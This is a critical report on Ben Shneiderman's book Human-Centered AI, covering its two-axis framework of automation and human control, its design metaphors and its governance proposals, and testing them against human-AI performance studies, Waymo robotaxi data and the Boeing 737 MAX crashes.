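# Ben Shneiderman's Human-Centered AI (2022): Its Arguments and Reception

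## What is the book, and how is it put together?

Oxford University Press published *Human-Centered AI*, by the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in early 2022. Shneiderman argues that designers should build artificial intelligence (AI) to extend what people can do, and should leave people in charge of it. He holds that a machine can do a great deal by itself while its users keep a great deal of control, contrary to a long habit of thought in engineering. In early 2023 the book won the computing and information sciences category of the PROSE Awards, which the Association of American Publishers gives to scholarly works.

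Shneiderman, born in 1947, comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. He founded the University of Maryland's laboratory for the subject and directed it from 1983 to 2000. In the early 1980s he set out the principles of direct manipulation, a style of interface in which users point at and drag objects on the screen instead of typing commands. His essay *Human-Centered AI*, in the winter 2021 issue of Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of a user who drops a file into the trash can, hears it clink and knows what has happened. His other field is information visualization, which presents data graphically so that people can explore it by eye. The biography in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered AI*, the notice of a talk at Princeton in November 2025, lists the treemap, a chart that shows a hierarchy as rectangles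 inside rectangles, among his inventions.

Shneiderman argued for user control of software long before the book. In 1997 he held public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that would act on their own initiative, based on what they knew of their user's interests. Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and steer. Shook (1998) gave his view as "We need tools, not robots" in the Forbes article *Banks that chat and other irrelevancies*. His position has shifted a little since. Wendy Grossman, in ZDNET's *Human-Centered AI, book review*, recalls discussing the same disagreement with him at a dinner some twenty years earlier and reports that he now gives more weight to sparing people repetitive work.

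Human-centered AI (HCAI) is Shneiderman's name for AI that extends human abilities while people keep control of it. The book defines HCAI by both its process and its product, in a passage that The New Atlantis's reviewer quotes at length. The process requires designers to watch users, test prototypes with them, and keep measuring how well people perform with the system. The product should "amplify, augment, empower, and enhance human performance". A team could meet one requirement without the other, for example by carefully user-testing a product that replaces most of its users.

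In the rest of this report, automation means the share of a task that a machine carries out by itself, and human control means users' power to direct, adjust, stop and override the machine. A digital camera offers plenty of both, because it can set focus and exposure while the photographer still gets the picture he or she wants.

### From papers to book

Grossman reports that the book grew out of 40 public lectures. Shneiderman's slides for an October 2019 talk at Stanford, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2019), already contain the contrast between rationalism and empiricism that he uses in Part 1. Three papers followed in 2020. One sets out a framework with human control on one axis and automation on the other. Another separates two goals of AI research, imitating people and making useful applications. The third makes fifteen recommendations about governance. Shneiderman writes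 on his web page for the project, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the book "greatly expands" on these papers.

Shneiderman reused material from his papers in the book, and from the book in his papers. A note in the February 2020 draft of the framework paper, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calls the draft an extract from a forthcoming book of the same title. Some of the draft's wording is unchanged, or nearly so, in the published book. The philosopher Gloria Andrada, in *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a list of broad goals from page 56 of the book (privacy, cybersecurity, social justice, the environment), and the draft has the same list in the same words. The New Atlantis quotes a passage from the book about regional control centers for cars, which is also in the draft almost word for word. The papers are therefore a decent guide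 to the book's framework, though not a substitute for a text several times as long.

### The five parts

| Part | Chapters | Pages | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What Is Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence? | 1–5 | 7–44 | Essay of 2021 |
| 2. Human-Centered AI Framework | 6–10 | 45–86 | Framework paper, 2020 |
| 3. Design Metaphors | 11–17 | 87–144 | Two-goals paper, 2020 |
| 4. Governance Structures | 18–23 | 145–228 | Governance paper, 2020 |
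| 5. Where Do We Go from Here? | 24–27 | 229–274 | Essay of 2021, on older adults |

Part 1 gives the philosophical case. In Part 2 Shneiderman develops the framework, and in Part 3 he proposes replacements for familiar images of AI, such as the robot teammate. Part 4, on governance, is the longest at 84 pages, nearly a third of the main text, and its chapter on software engineering takes up 28 of them. After Part 5, the book ends with a personal epilogue and almost a hundred pages of notes, bibliography and indexes.

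Each part ends with a chapter called "Summary and Skeptic's Corner". According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022), Shneiderman uses it to present counter-arguments that readers might raise against the preceding chapters. These chapters are at most eight pages long, including the summary, and the one in Part 5 is only two. Andrada gives an example from page 225, at the end of the governance part. Shneiderman reports the objection that AI is an extractive industry that harms the environment, workers and users, and then replies that "more positive outcomes are possible". This expresses hope but does not answer the objection. The chapters make the book more candid than a plain manifesto, but Shneiderman chooses the objections and decides when he has answered them.

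Part 5 is about the future. Shneiderman wants HCAI research to support citizen science (research in which members of the public gather or sort the data), counter misinformation, help find treatments and vaccines, and protect the environment. In one chapter, he proposes ways to assess whether a system deserves trust. Another is about caring for older adults and learning from them. He also discusses China's plans to lead in AI.

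The paperback came out in Australia on 3 July 2025. The publisher's listing for Shneiderman's *Human-Centered AI* (2025) has the same 27 chapters and epilogue as the hardback, and shows no sign of a new preface or revisions for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. A listing would not show small corrections, but buyers in 2025 were very probably getting a text that Shneiderman finished before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He has discussed generative AI elsewhere, for instance in the Princeton talk, whose abstract calls it "impressively powerful, but alarmingly flawed".

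### Rationalism and empiricism

Shneiderman begins the argument of Part 1 by asking where designers should get their confidence that a system will work. In the Issues in Science and Technology essay, he sorts thinkers into rationalists and empiricists. Rationalists trust logic, formal methods and sharp categories, and they can work without leaving the laboratory. He includes Aristotle, Descartes and the statistician Ronald Fisher, who rejected early data on the risks of smoking. Empiricists go out to observe the world and expect it to surprise them. This group includes Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo, David Hume and John Tukey, a statistician who urged people to graph their data.

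In Shneiderman's account, AI research is mostly rationalist. Researchers prize elegant algorithms and score them on well-defined tasks. Success at those tasks encourages them to believe they can perfect the rules, which in turn encourages them to design systems that run without human oversight. These systems fail when real conditions no longer resemble those in the laboratory. His best example is Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008 and predicted flu outbreaks from what people typed into the search engine. It worked for a while, but then people searched differently, Google revised its search algorithms, and the predictions became so inaccurate that Google closed the site.

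Shneiderman's use of "rationalism" and "empiricism" is shaky as history of philosophy. Philosophers normally use rationalism to mean the view that reason alone can yield substantial knowledge, and empiricism to mean the view that knowledge comes from experience. By that standard, a neural network that learns from millions of examples fits poorly under rationalism, and so does Aristotle, who dissected animals. The labels work better as names for the habits of testing in the laboratory and testing in the field.

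Even then, the argument holds only if laboratory tests miss conditions that matter in use, and Flu Trends is good evidence that they do. The researchers' outlook, rather than cost, haste or competition, must also be what produces badly supervised machines, and Flu Trends is no evidence for that. Killoran and Park (2024), in *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, a review for business ethicists, say cautiously that the rationalist approach "may explain why catastrophes occur".

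The book's examples do not always fit neatly into the rationalist or empiricist camp. Grossman describes an opening comparison in which the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with a couple of buttons, is the rationalist product and the digital camera, with its many choices, is the empiricist one. Yet the reviewer for The New Atlantis says Shneiderman is delighted with the Roomba's commercial success, and adds that owners of recent models can set cleaning schedules for different rooms from a phone. The newer Roombas have different controls, which the manufacturer could add without adopting empiricism.

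A bigger gap is that empiricism alone cannot justify human control, because observing users can produce evidence against it. Field evidence on airbags, for example, favors full automation because no driver could react in time, and Shneiderman accepts this in the 2020 draft. According to Killoran and Park, he adds that no amount of testing will remove every risk from a highly automated system, so people must always be able to intervene. This argument is persuasive where a person has time to act and would act better than the machine, but much less so elsewhere.

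Shneiderman finds value in both approaches and blends them, according to the publisher's abstract of *Summary and Skeptic's Corner* (2022), the chapter that closes Part 1. He does not ask anyone to give up laboratory work.

### People and computers

Shneiderman answers no to the question in chapter 3's title, whether people and computers belong in the same category. According to Andrada, he insists throughout the book that the two differ and that people should therefore not be the model for computers. In an extract that Engadget published, *Hitting the Books*, he lists things computers have that people lack, including huge databases, superhuman sensors and powerful effectors (the parts that act on the world). A designer who tries to copy a person may waste these advantages. The New Atlantis's reviewer borrows the historian Lewis Mumford's comparison to airplanes, which do not flap their wings.

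In his Issues in Science and Technology essay, Shneiderman gives two reasons for keeping the categories apart, and they are not equally strong. One is that machines lack curiosity, common sense and emotions, and that machine learning repeats the past along with its mistakes. This describes the technology of 2021, and the argument weakens as machines improve. Systems built since then handle many problems that seemed to require human common sense.

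The other reason is responsibility. People answer for what happens when they use a machine, so they must be able to anticipate what it will do. This holds however good the machine is, because even an extremely capable autopilot cannot pay damages or lose its license. But the argument depends on a link between the person who answers for the outcome and the person at the controls, and that link is looser than Shneiderman makes it sound. An elevator passenger controls very little, and if the cable fails we hold the manufacturer or the maintenance firm responsible. Responsibility does require that some person can understand and correct the system, but whether that person has to be the user is a separate question.

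Getting from "computers differ from people" to "do not build computers that resemble people" also requires the premise that imitation makes worse products. That premise needs evidence about particular products, and Shneiderman takes it up in Part 3.

### Automation and jobs

Chapter 4, on whether automation, AI and robots will cause widespread unemployment, is only six pages long. Shneiderman had already given the core of his answer in a remark that appears in UXmatters' *Book Review* (2019), a review of a different book on AI at work. He argued that automation raises productivity and lowers costs, lower costs expand demand, and expanded demand raises employment, "which is what has happened at Amazon and FedEx".

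Employment in a business, measured in hours, equals its output multiplied by the hours of work in each unit. If a parcel company automates its depots and halves the hours per parcel, it must carry more than twice as many parcels before it needs more staff than it had. If wages are half of its costs, the saving lets it cut prices by about a quarter, and that cut would have to more than double its sales for staffing to grow. Sales do grow that much in some young industries, but in other industries customers already buy about as much as they want.

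Amazon and FedEx are weak evidence because part of their growth came from shops and carriers that lost business to them. Better evidence comes from whole economies, where customers can spend what they save on parcels on other things and so create work elsewhere. In his survey *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, the economist David Autor (2015) finds that two centuries of automation brought no apparent long-run rise in unemployment, and that the share of people in work rose during the twentieth century. He also reports the objection that the past cannot settle how automation and employment will interact in future. Shneiderman's argument depends on AI resembling earlier machines in this respect, which the historical record cannot show.

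A steady unemployment rate can also hide serious harm to workers. In *Automation, AI & Work*, Tyson and Zysman (2022) expect AI to create demand for people in new tasks, but they conjecture that it will also continue or intensify employment polarization and wage stagnation. Shneiderman concedes much of this in the abstract of *Summary and Skeptic's Corner*, where he calls the disruptions to people's working lives real and asks for substantial efforts to improve worker welfare and reduce inequality.

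His second claim about jobs is in tension with the first. The Next Web (2022) quotes him saying that a human-centered approach will "calm fears of robot-led unemployment". But if all automation eventually raises employment, jobs are no reason to prefer HCAI over its rivals. If jobs instead depend on choosing designs that help workers rather than replace them, the general optimism about automation was too hasty. Even designs that help workers may not protect jobs, since a firm may decide it needs only one accountant if a tool lets that person do the work of three.

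The people who pay for designs largely decide which ones get built. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) argues that AI patents focus heavily on replacing tasks because current incentives mainly reward cutting costs. If this is right, good design advice will not be enough to protect jobs, because the companies commissioning the designs have a financial reason to ignore it.

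## Can a machine be highly automated and still under human control?

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 up it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

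Each step up takes something away from the person, so on this scale more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman attacks that trade-off in Part 2 of the book. In the 2020 draft of his framework paper, he calls the levels "mind-limiting" and complains that the Society of Automotive Engineers built the same trade-off into its six levels for self-driving cars. He had once taught it himself. His slides for a June 2022 talk show that his textbook's wording changed from balancing automation and human control in the 1986 edition to ensuring human control while increasing automation in the 2016 edition.

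Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had already made the scale more flexible in 2000. They split a task into four stages (gathering information, analyzing it, deciding, acting) so that a designer could automate one stage heavily and another lightly. Shneiderman replies that the underlying goal was still full automation. He is objecting to what engineers wanted more than to the four-stage scheme, which works in much the same way as his own best examples.

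### The two axes

Shneiderman's two-dimensional framework plots automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical axis, so a design can score high or low on each.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle | Digital camera, elevator |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman wants most designs for complex, poorly understood tasks to be in the top right. If a camera's autofocus settles on a bush, the user can move the focus to the person behind it by touching them on the screen. An elevator passenger presses a button, sees it light up and watches the floor numbers change, while the machinery operates the doors and safety brakes and coordinates several cars. Firefighters can override the automatic controls. To get such results, Shneiderman tells designers to keep the relevant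 objects in view, make actions quick and reversible, and acknowledge everything the user does.

Shneiderman does not think every product should combine high automation with high human control. He accepts low human control for pacemakers and airbags, which leave no time for anyone to step in, and asks for very thorough testing instead. Piano playing calls for little automation, because people play for the sake of playing. He also allows a task to move toward computer control once its surroundings are predictable. His example is the elevator shaft, which is odd, because he also uses the elevator to illustrate high human control.

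Two edges of the chart are danger zones. Excessive automation, at the far right, leaves people too little control to prevent or correct failures. Shneiderman's examples are the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX and a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. According to his essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the Tesla could not distinguish a white truck from the sky and drove into it. In its report on the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board warned against introducing automation "because we can".

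The opposite danger is excessive human control, which lets people make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman's remedies include ignition locks that test a driver's breath for alcohol, train systems that prevent speeding on curves, and jet engine thrust reversers that engage only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. All of these limit what the user can do, so he is asking for the right amount of human control rather than the maximum, and that requires some way to measure it.

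The draft offers no objective measures of control and autonomy, though Shneiderman names them as an important direction for research. Without them, two engineers who disagree about where a car belongs on the chart cannot settle the question by examining the car. Excessive automation is also easy to diagnose after a crash but much harder to spot in a design.

### Four designs for pain relief

Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives painkillers to hospital patients. He describes a version for each quadrant, and he named the versions in his slides for an earlier talk (Shneiderman, 2021).

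The morphine drip bag (low automation, low control) delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. The automatic dispenser (high automation, low control) varies the dose according to the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, but the sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels.

The patient-guided dispenser combines low automation with high human control. The patient squeezes a trigger to receive a dose. To guard against overdoses, the device locks for 6 to 10 minutes after each dose and caps the total over a period of 1 to 4 hours.

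The patient-guided and clinician-monitored system combines high automation with high human control. The patient still squeezes a trigger, but sensors and machine learning now set the dose to suit the patient and the disease, and the device shows why it limits the medicine. Staff in a hospital control center monitor hundreds of these devices, deal with power cuts and other failures, and review the audit trails, which record what each device did.

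In this last design, the patient decides when to ask for relief. The machine sets the dose and can withhold it. Clinicians supervise and intervene, and engineers use the records to improve the next model. With the simpler dispenser, patients also controlled the size of the dose, within the limits, so the advanced system gives them, if anything, less control. The additional human control belongs to the hospital staff. This may well be the best of the four designs, though Shneiderman cites no trial of it. But the chart's vertical axis combines powers that different people hold.

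### Is choosing a setting really control?

In remarks to the blog TechTalks, which The Next Web republished, Shneiderman explained the camera example by saying that designers can automate some tasks heavily while leaving people in charge of "creative and personal preference tasks". On this description, each task still involves the old trade-off between automation and control. The camera calculates the exposure, and the photographer chooses the subject and the moment. The camera as a whole rates high on both automation and human control because it combines many tasks and divides them sensibly. This is useful to designers who may have assumed they had to pick one level of automation for everything, but it is a more modest finding than a way to have full automation and full control of the same decision.

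Overrides somewhat strengthen Shneiderman's case that a machine can be highly automated and still under human control. A user who can touch the screen to move a camera's focus keeps the power to decide, even if the camera decides 99 times out of 100. Control can therefore stay high as automation rises if it means having that power, but not if it means what the user actually does.

However, powers that people rarely use tend to become useless. The Tesla driver in the 2016 crash had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and so formally had the power to prevent it. Shneiderman reasonably blames the design. The name "Autopilot" suggested more than the system could do, and the car let drivers ignore its warnings to watch the road. But near the end of the draft he also concedes that difficult questions remain about people losing skills they may need when the automation fails, and about staying vigilant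 when they have little to do. Better automation makes both problems worse, because the driver gets less practice and sees fewer failures. The trade-off between automation and human control therefore remains whatever the interface looks like, because of how human attention works.

Choosing a goal is also different from being able to override a machine. A goal is enough to control a thermostat, since the owner can feel whether the room is warm and a mistake means only a chilly evening. Someone who tells a car to drive to the airport has also chosen a goal, but cannot correct a misjudged left turn by choosing another one. Shneiderman says that designers should consider the consequences of mistakes and whether users can reverse them. That seems right, and it implies that the same button press can give a user enough control over one machine but very little over another.

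### What should designers imitate?

Part 3 of the book is about designers' mental images. Shneiderman distinguishes a science goal of emulating people from an innovation goal of making useful products. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's review, the science goal covers human-like vision, comprehension, thought and action, and has produced a lot of work on robots that walk or respond emotionally. The reviewer adds that Shneiderman is "not really a fan".

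Shneiderman's science and innovation goals are harder to separate than their names suggest. A camera that finds faces to focus on uses results from machine vision research, which falls under the science goal. His case is stronger as advice about finished products, because a camera can still look and behave like a camera even if one of its components came from an attempt to copy a human ability.

He then offers four replacements for common images of AI. The products come from his 2022 slides.

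| Common image | Shneiderman's alternative | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent, software that thinks like a person | Supertool, a powerful AI-based tool that a person directs | Bloomberg Terminal, used to follow and analyze financial markets |
| Teammate, a robot that cooperates as a colleague would | Tele-bot, a machine that a person operates, often at a distance | Da Vinci surgical system |
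| Assured autonomy, a system guaranteed to behave well by itself | Control center, from which people supervise automated systems | Hospital control center |
| Social robot, with a human-like appearance or manner | Active appliance, which acts by itself within chosen settings | Roomba |

The pairs overlap, as the Human Factors reviewer notes, and some of the alternatives do not guarantee the user much control. Shneiderman lists the implanted pacemaker as an active appliance in his slides, although he places it in the low-control corner of his own chart. A cardiologist can adjust a pacemaker, but the patient has little control over it.

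Part of the argument for these images is commercial. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo was popular at trade shows but had trouble with basic practical tasks, while ordinary households adopted robot vacuums and smart thermostats, which look nothing like people. This is decent evidence against humanoid household robots of that period, but not against everything that resembles a person. Shneiderman already had to make an exception for voice interfaces in his 2021 essay, and chatbots have since become another, very large one.

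Angelique Taylor, who designs robotic systems for hospitals, reviewed the book in Issues in Science and Technology (*AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, 2022). She disagrees with Shneiderman that people should use supertools instead of robots. She argues that some jobs need a robot with a body, and gives the example of the da Vinci system, which works through smaller incisions than a surgeon could manage with traditional techniques. She also objects that Shneiderman sees computers only as tools, never as potential teammates or partners.

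Shneiderman has a good answer about bodies, because he accepts machines with arms and uses the da Vinci as an example of a tele-bot. His slides quote the manufacturer's statement that "Robots don't perform surgery" and that the surgeon does, by guiding the instruments from a console. Taylor's example is more awkward for his chart. She classes the da Vinci as high control and low automation, whereas he cites surgical robots as a case of automation giving people finer control, and neither has a measure that would show who is right.

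Shneiderman's best reply to the idea of machines as partners is again that only people answer for the outcome. He adds in the 2021 essay that people at work belong to a web of supervisors, peers and staff whom they want to please and respect. His slogan is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop". This is a good reason not to let a machine share the blame, but a weaker reason to avoid machines that take the initiative or adapt to their users, which is much of what roboticists want from a partner. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook, Xu (2026) reports that the debate continues, and treats AI as "tool + collaborator" with final authority reserved for people. If Shneiderman and Taylor both accepted that arrangement, they would mostly be arguing about the word "partner". The word could still matter if it leads users to trust a machine too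 much, which would have to be tested with users.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Shneiderman promises that designs with high control and high automation will dramatically increase human performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) allows a rough check by pooling 106 experiments that each measured how well people performed alone, AI alone, and the two together. Its measure of effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

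People with AI did better than people without it by 0.64, but the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

Two tasks from a single experiment show the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that knowing when to overrule the machine depends on being good at the task.

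This is a problem for the argument for human control, because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Giving people the final say seems to help when they are the better judge and to hurt otherwise, and as AI improves, people will be the better judge in fewer tasks. For the follow-up study *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. On average, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but still fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, since few experiments tested the AI alone.

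A defender of Shneiderman can fairly say that most of these experiments are poor tests of his designs. Typically the computer makes a suggestion and the person accepts or declines it, which is about level 4 on the scale he rejects. In the 2026 data, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, much as a photographer and a camera do. The 2024 study had only three experiments in which the researchers fixed such a division beforehand, too few to support a conclusion. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found tentative evidence that combinations also did better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out.

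But if each part of a task went to whoever does it better, the machine would get more parts as it improved. The experiments show that giving a person the final say can make the results worse. They cannot show that removing people would be wise, because they provide little evidence about rare disasters or lost skills, which are Shneiderman's main worries.

### The robotaxi problem

Cars are a harder test because Shneiderman came close to making a forecast about them. In the 2020 draft he plotted that year's self-driving cars as highly automated with inadequate human control, and set a goal of reliable, safe and trustworthy cars by 2040, with high levels of both automation and human control. He thought cars in which passengers could read or sleep might not arrive within the next decade. In the 2021 essay he wanted "safety-first cars" instead, with better collision avoidance, better controls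 for the driver, and highway management centers modeled on air traffic control.

Waymo's robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had driven over 270 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injuries or worse. In an independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

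The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the institute's study, and that robotaxis often drive empty, so a collision has fewer people to injure. Empty cars could make Waymo's injury figures look better but do not explain a lower crash rate. Waymo accounts for the freeway difference by comparing its cars only with human drivers on surface streets. Both studies use ordinary drivers as the baseline, which is a bigger limitation for Shneiderman's argument. Neither shows that a robotaxi is safer than an alert driver in the kind of safety-first car he proposed.

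Even so, Waymo achieved these results without giving passengers more control over the driving. Shneiderman could answer that city driving in mapped areas has become predictable enough for the low-control corner of his chart. He could also say that robotaxis already have high human control, since the passenger picks a destination and the company oversees the fleet. If pressing a floor button makes an elevator highly controlled, choosing an address seems to do the same for a taxi. But then he needs another reason for marking down the self-driving cars of 2020. Because robotaxis fit in either corner, their success cannot count for or against the framework until someone says how to measure control.

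Robotaxi failures offer better support for Shneiderman. Some robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Machine Record, an online registry of such cases, reports that on November 6, 2026 the US road safety regulator began to examine whether Waymo's repair had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo had said that its corrective software was fully in place by November 17, 2025, yet most of the reported incidents came after that date. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. A passenger who noticed the flashing lights could not have taken control of the car, and even if they could, that would not have fixed the other 2,894 vehicles. Correcting a fault like this requires people with access to the software and the incident records, and a regulator that can make them use that access.

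## What does the book learn from aviation, and who should oversee AI?

Aviation has had people with that kind of access for decades, and Shneiderman draws both a warning and a model from it. Killoran and Park recount that the book opens with the warning. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

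### The two crashes

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them differently, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, the company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because a wing loses lift when that angle is too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one.

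The fullest account of Boeing's decisions is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

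In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted, refurbished sensor that gave false readings, which led MCAS to push the nose down. A third pilot, traveling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, which disconnect electric power from the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches.

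The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it, and 13 minutes after takeoff the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nobody had told these pilots that MCAS existed, or what had worked the day before. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing had set events in motion, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

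The Ethiopian crew had more information. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reconstructed their flight in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Just after takeoff, the left and right sensors diverge. The left soon reads 74.5°, the right about 15°. The captain's control column starts to shake, a false stall warning. |
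| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain pulls back with a force of about 90 pounds. |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again. The captain counters it with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabilizer. |
| 05:40:38 | At about this time, on the first officer's suggestion, the crew uses the cutout switches. |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS issues a third command, but the stabilizer does not move. |
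| 05:41:56 | The first officer, who has tried to trim by hand, reports that it is not working. |
| 05:43:11 | The crew has restored the electric power and trims the nose up twice, briefly. |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS activates for about 5 seconds and the aircraft dives. |
| 05:43:44 | The recorders stop, with the nose more than 40° down. |

The cutout switches did stop MCAS. But as the bureau's earlier *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) explains, they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, leaving them only a wheel to turn by hand. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the plane was flying at or above its 340-knot speed limit. At that speed, the force of the air on the tail probably made the wheel too hard to turn. Restoring the power brought back both the electric trim and MCAS.

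Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, and American and French authorities criticized it harshly, according to AviationPros's *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, causing the false reading. It also called the complaint about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash.

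### Was this excessive automation?

Shneiderman puts MCAS in his danger zone of excessive automation. In the 2020 draft, he says the designers believed their system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Killoran and Park find the same explanation in the book.

The House committee's evidence, published seven months after the draft, suggests a different motive. Boeing had seen a test pilot struggle with an MCAS failure, and it wanted to avoid the cost of extra certification and training. It relied on pilots to handle any malfunction but withheld the information they needed to do so. Overconfidence in machines is therefore a poor explanation of what went wrong. The evidence still strengthens Shneiderman's practical advice, because it shows that a company can claim people are in charge of a system, and even base its safety case on that claim,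 without checking whether they can do the job.

The three flights help separate the effect of hiding MCAS from the effect of designing it badly. The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft with the same bad sensor, and the crew that survived had someone in the cockpit who knew what to do. This is good evidence that hidden automation is dangerous, though having an extra person in the cockpit may have helped too. The Ethiopian pilots also knew about the cutout switches and used them within 40 seconds of the first MCAS activation, but they still crashed. They needed a way to stop MCAS without losing electric trim.

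A more basic remedy would have been for the software to compare the two sensors and do nothing when they disagreed widely. On the Ethiopian flight, their readings differed by as much as 59 degrees. This fix would have required no additional human control. Indonesian investigators also stressed the reliance on a single sensor when they briefed victims' families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Much of the case is about ordinary engineering mistakes, which would have been mistakes wherever MCAS sat on Shneiderman's chart.

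It is also an odd opening example for a book about AI. Taylor calls MCAS "AI software" in her Issues in Science and Technology review, but MCAS followed a fixed rule and learned nothing from data. It responded to the false reading as its designers had specified. A careful engineer could find the flaw on paper, and in 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Engineers often cannot inspect a neural network this way. The lesson about telling users what a machine may do applies to both kinds of software, but the crashes provide no evidence about problems specific to machine learning, such as failures on unfamiliar data.

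### Flight recorders and near misses

Shneiderman's positive lesson from aviation is that an industry can learn from its failures if it keeps good records and lets outsiders study them. The Ethiopian aircraft's data recorder held 1,790 kinds of measurement covering about 73 hours and 16 flights. French specialists read it under the direction of the Ethiopian investigators, with American and European officials and Boeing taking part, and the data showed what the stabilizer was doing second by second.

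Shneiderman wants AI systems to keep audit trails in the same way. Taylor reports that the book gives successful examples from aircraft, the stock market, industrial robots and autonomous vehicles. According to the 2020 draft, trading algorithms cause huge losses within minutes in a flash crash, but market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades.

Taylor also lists questions that Shneiderman discusses, including what data to keep and who should have access to it, given the risks to privacy and the risk of falsification. Learning systems are also harder to explain from logs. A sensor reading and a stabilizer position are enough to explain a plane's dive, but a log of all of a neural network's inputs and outputs shows what it did and may not show why. The log could therefore settle who was responsible without showing engineers what to fix.

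Near misses matter too, because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The Lion Air flight to Jakarta on October 28 was a near miss. If its captain had reported using the cutout switches, the next crew might have known to try them. Shneiderman recommends that organizations collect and review such cases, and one of his models is NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation.

However, using these records to prevent accidents conflicts with using them as legal evidence. International rules make prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and exclude apportioning blame, but Taylor says that audit trails can also serve as evidence of legal liability. An engineer or pilot who expects a report to be used in court has a reason not to write it. Aviation keeps safety investigations separate from legal proceedings for this reason, and an AI industry that copied the recorders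 without this separation might get fewer honest reports.

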